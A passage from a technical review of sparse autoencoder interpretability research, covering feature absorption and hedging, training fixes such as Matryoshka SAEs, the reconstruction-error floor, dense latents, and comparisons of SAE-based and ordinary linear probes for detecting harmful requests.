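Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using nested groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The number of latents per first letter fell from about three to one. But the share of variance explained also fell, from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for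 "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent for female names that still fired on both.

These figures leave out another problem, feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each, a latent that should represent only one of them also mixes in part of the other, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

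The toy features from before show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction, and no constant terms. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it also includes about a quarter as much of the child direction, it reconstructs the parent slightly worse when the parent is alone but does better when both are present, and the average error drops to about 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found roughly this mixture when they trained a one-latent SAE on features with the same rates. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the child occurs only when the latent is already firing. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

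To detect hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with a copy of the SAE trained for equally long without new latents. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but some remained at every width, including 65,536.

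In a separate test, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent style sheets (CSS) in web pages. Of the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often links to style sheets, lost the most of this direction. Before the addition, ablating the "rel" latent would also have removed some of the style-sheet direction, which its label doesn't cover.

The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, and the smallest group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE has only 2,048 latents. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso balanced the two by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one worked well, which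 gives the smallest of five groups a weight of about 0.32. The resulting SAE beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, and absorption stayed low. Heavier inner weights did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that no single weight can always balance every pair of features.

### Masking words and penalising overlap

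Another approach changes the training text. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30% of tokens at random with "..." before running the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to disrupt the co-occurrence of features that lets absorption lower the SAE's training loss.

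They added this masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. On a scale where 100 is best, the absorption score at an L0 of 20 rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 80 or 160, masking slightly lowered Gemma's score. The gains are modest and were reported without any measure of variation between training runs, and the SAEs were narrow enough that hedging is a concern. Masking can separate "short" from the words that usually surround it, but it can't break a link that holds by definition, such as the one between "short" and starting with S.

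C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, instead penalizes latents that overlap. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch of tokens, then adds the two results. The penalty is this total multiplied by the square of the directions' similarity, so it is zero when the directions are at right angles.

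Summing over a batch helps because it can make the penalty higher with absorption than without it. Suppose that 100 tokens start with S and ten of them are "short". Without absorption, the latent values add up to 100 + 10 = 110. With full absorption, they add up to 90 + 10√2, or about 104, so an ordinary L1 penalty favours absorption. The sum of roots is instead lower without absorption (√100 + √10, or about 13.2) than with it (√90 + √20, or about 14.0). This reversal isn't guaranteed for every pair of features and every degree of absorption. Jin and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for it, which held in 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

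In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 100, the average absorption rate was 0.191 for BatchTopK and 0.066 for C²R. OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises only similarity between decoder directions, scored 0.082, and its uncertainty range overlaps with C²R's. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest, at 0.036. Jin and colleagues argue that C²R is still the better compromise because it doesn't harm reconstruction. But the difference is small. On a scale where 1 means that the SAE leaves the model's predictions unchanged, C²R scored 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960. C²R has a clearer advantage in keeping decoder directions distinct, with an average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for Matryoshka SAEs. Its developers acknowledge that C²R may also suppress legitimate latents whose features happen to have similar directions.

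Matryoshka training, preferably with reduced weights on the inner groups, is the best-supported way to get general latents with few gaps. None of these methods eliminates absorption, and the benchmark covers only first-letter features.

### Latents as detectors and as parts of a circuit

If a latent is used as a detector, these gaps matter more than the same number of random misses would, because they occur where the SAE has a more specific latent. For example, if an SAE has a general latent for deception and another for fake invoices, the general latent might stay silent on every fake invoice, however blatant. A wider SAE could make this worse.

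Comparing the latent with a linear probe can reveal such gaps if the labelled cases are varied. Where the probe fires and the latent doesn't, researchers can look for another firing latent whose decoder direction overlaps with the probe's. Absorption moves the parent direction to another latent but keeps it in the reconstruction, so summing the contributions of all firing latents along that direction can recover the signal. But by then the researchers have a working probe and may not need the latent.

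Absorption also complicates circuits, which are accounts of how parts of a model work together to produce an output. A researcher might expect a single "starts with S" latent to explain how the model names the first letter of any word that starts with S. With absorption, the account also needs a latent for "short" and for every other absorbed word. If ablating the S latent has no effect on "short", the model may still use that word's first letter.

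Edits to the model can be equally uneven. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely between words. For some, the model switched completely to the new letter, while for others its answer didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already silent does nothing, but the researchers didn't check whether the unchanged words were the ones affected by absorption.

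## What is in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out?

Absorption can occur even when an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, but in practice there is always some reconstruction error. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error of always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than that guess.

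A wider dictionary lowers the FVU, but apparently only so far. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. They fitted the error with a formula of this form, where n is the width and k is the number of latents that fire on each token:

FVU = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. B(k) doesn't depend on the dictionary's width, so it sets a floor on the FVU, and including it substantially improved the fit. With the fitted constants and k = 32, the FVU is about 0.42 at 131,072 latents and 0.30 at 16 million, while the floor is 0.20. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take more than 20 trillion latents. Raising k to 128 lowers the floor only to 0.18.

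The floor is an extrapolation, and it can't hold for an unlimited dictionary, because such a dictionary could give each activation its own latent. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, and that extra latents would reduce the resulting error so slowly that the curve looks flat. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that they fitted the formula at only one layer of GPT-4. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a floor in its formula, but its widest SAE has only four times as many latents as its narrowest, which is too small a range to locate a floor reliably.

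The part the SAE leaves out affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. On a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. Zeroing the activations does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

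### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used "dark matter" for features that are too rare for an SAE to learn. An SAE with 13 million latents had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. SAEs might be unable to learn the rarest features without far more efficient training methods.

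*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) looked for concepts that the model knows but the SAE has no latent for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the paper found latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents still firing at the end of training, which was about 12 million in this SAE. By this rule, an SAE needs roughly a billion working latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

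*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, which is different from the number of features it misses. A million features that each occur once in a billion tokens would together appear about once in a thousand tokens, so an SAE could miss them all and still leave little variance unexplained. Noise could also increase the unexplained variance even if the SAE missed no features.

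### How much of the error is predictable?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the error follows a pattern. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

A regression that predicted the squared length of the SAE's error from the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance, and did worst in the first and last few layers. Except in the first few layers, predictions were much worse when they used just one of the token, the length of the activation or the number of firing latents.

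If the error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned, we would expect a linear probe to be able to predict its squared length. Suppose the error contains two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 3 when present. Its squared length is 4 if only the weaker feature is present, 9 if only the stronger one is, and 13 if both are. A linear probe gives exactly these numbers if it adds twice the overlap with the weaker feature's direction to three times the overlap with the stronger one's. Random noise has no such structure.

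Another regression predicted the error vector and explained between 15% and 72% of its variance. The researchers infer that SAEs consistently fail to learn large parts of the activation space. They also checked an alternative explanation, that the SAEs only make reconstructions too short, as the publicly released Gemma SAEs do by about 10%. If so, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

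Adding the predicted error to the reconstruction would make it more accurate but no easier to read, because the linear map has no sparse latents to label. It does allow the error to be split into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. If Bx is the prediction, the nonlinear FVU is:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

R² is the share of the activation's variance that the reconstruction and the prediction explain together. For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the linear map predicts half of the error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15. If a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the map predicts 40% of its error, the nonlinear FVU is still 0.15.

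Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, a wider SAE had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error at a fixed L0. In the four other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available for those layers. A higher L0 also reduced the nonlinear error.

Wider SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a narrow SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's errors well, though less well as the difference in width grew. Widening an SAE therefore mostly makes the same errors slightly smaller.

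### Where the error might come from

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

SAE error = unlearned features + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. The introduced error arises when the SAE gets the direction or strength of a learned feature wrong. Only the error from unlearned features should shrink much as the dictionary grows. The linear error shrinks and the nonlinear error doesn't, so the researchers suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. If so, much of the floor comes from the SAE rather than from anything hidden in the model.

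To check whether their method can separate these sources, they built artificial activations with known errors. They took an SAE's reconstructions, treated them as activations, and ran them through the SAE again. They removed latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The method's estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise.

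The method failed on a different kind of artificial data, made by adding up random directions drawn from a set of 100,000. Leaving out some of the directions should have produced no nonlinear error, since the researchers had added no noise. But the estimate changed with the number of directions left out, and was worst when about half were missing. Engels and colleagues reply that random directions are a poor stand-in for a model's features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports them. It found that artificial activations behaved more like real ones when they copied the statistics and geometry of SAE latents, but even these didn't fully match real activations. The successful check relies on the uncertain assumption that the missing part of an activation resembles the part that SAEs already capture.

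The researchers also took a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated labelling. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. These differences are in the direction the proposal predicts, but they are modest, and the SAE trained on the linear error, which is supposed to be learnable, still left more than half of its variance unexplained.

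A better encoder should reduce the error that the SAE introduces. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents that let the same number fire. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, the encoder's choice of latents isn't the main cause. The decoder directions might be wrong, or the limit on how many latents can fire might be too low.

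They had more success with information from earlier in the model. The activation they studied is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of attention and a block of neurons. Reconstructions of these three inputs each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

A circuit built from SAE latents needs an extra term at each point, often called an error node, for whatever the SAE missed there. The error node affects the output but has no label, so an explanation that reaches it stops there. Engels and colleagues describe these terms as large in current circuit analysis. Their method could help researchers who trace circuits, but it would explain only a small part of these terms.

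### Does the error do unusual damage?

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined the puzzling finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. SAEs therefore seemed to make their errors in the directions that affect the predictions most.

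Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result for GPT-2 Small but argued that a random direction is an unfair comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. They instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction. An earlier comparison had moved the activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original and so exaggerates the effect. Most of the gap disappeared against the new baseline. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim couldn't explain why.

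SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. That is still far more than random noise does, so a small reconstruction error isn't necessarily harmless.

### Signals that are almost always on

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is absent from most tokens, but some information a model needs is always relevant, such as the current token's position in the sentence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were accidents of training.

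To test whether the activations cause dense latents, researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before, so the cause lies in the activations.

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, others track how uncertain the model is about the next token, and others raise the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter.

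Other latents seem to change their meaning from text to text, so a fixed label would be wrong for them even if they fired reliably. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model by adding these latents' directions to its activations, then asked a second model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

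Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are just noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their results make a dense component in activations more plausible. But the results concern what SAEs capture, so they don't establish how much of the remaining error comes from such a component.

### Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests. They trained linear probes on the raw activations of a Gemma 2 9B chat model and compared them with probes that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the latent-based probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They therefore included new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts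 designed to get around a model's safeguards) in the test.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single latent did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap. They were almost perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on new data than the ordinary probe, the opposite of what the team had expected. The SAEs did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, which it then removed. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

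*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple alternatives were about as good as SAE probes at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

These results may have explanations other than SAEs missing concepts. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent. The ordinary probe would then be combining many features, and the SAE could be working as intended.

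Artificial data avoids this ambiguity because researchers know which features it contains. In *SynthSAEBench*, ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. These concepts are common and exist as single features, so the SAE's lower score can't be explained by rare concepts or by concepts that aren't single features. The comparison can't show how large the gap is in a language model, but it suggests that the SAEs cause part of it.

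Better reconstruction may not close this gap. Newer SAEs have lower error at the same sparsity, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this may be a poor guide to how useful they are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Testing whether newer designs also lower the floor would require training each design at many widths.

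### When no latent matches a concept

An SAE may have no latent for a concept that the model represents, either because the concept is too rare, like the missing London boroughs, or because it lies in a part of the activation that SAEs of every width reconstruct poorly.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Neither label contains the city's name, so a search for it would fail even though no information is missing.

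If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can train a linear probe to help tell these cases apart. If the probe finds the concept in the raw activations but not in the reconstructions, the SAE has probably lost it. If the probe finds it in both, the information has survived and is probably spread across latents with other labels. Researchers can't use this method to search for concepts nobody has thought of, because they have no labelled examples to train the probe on.
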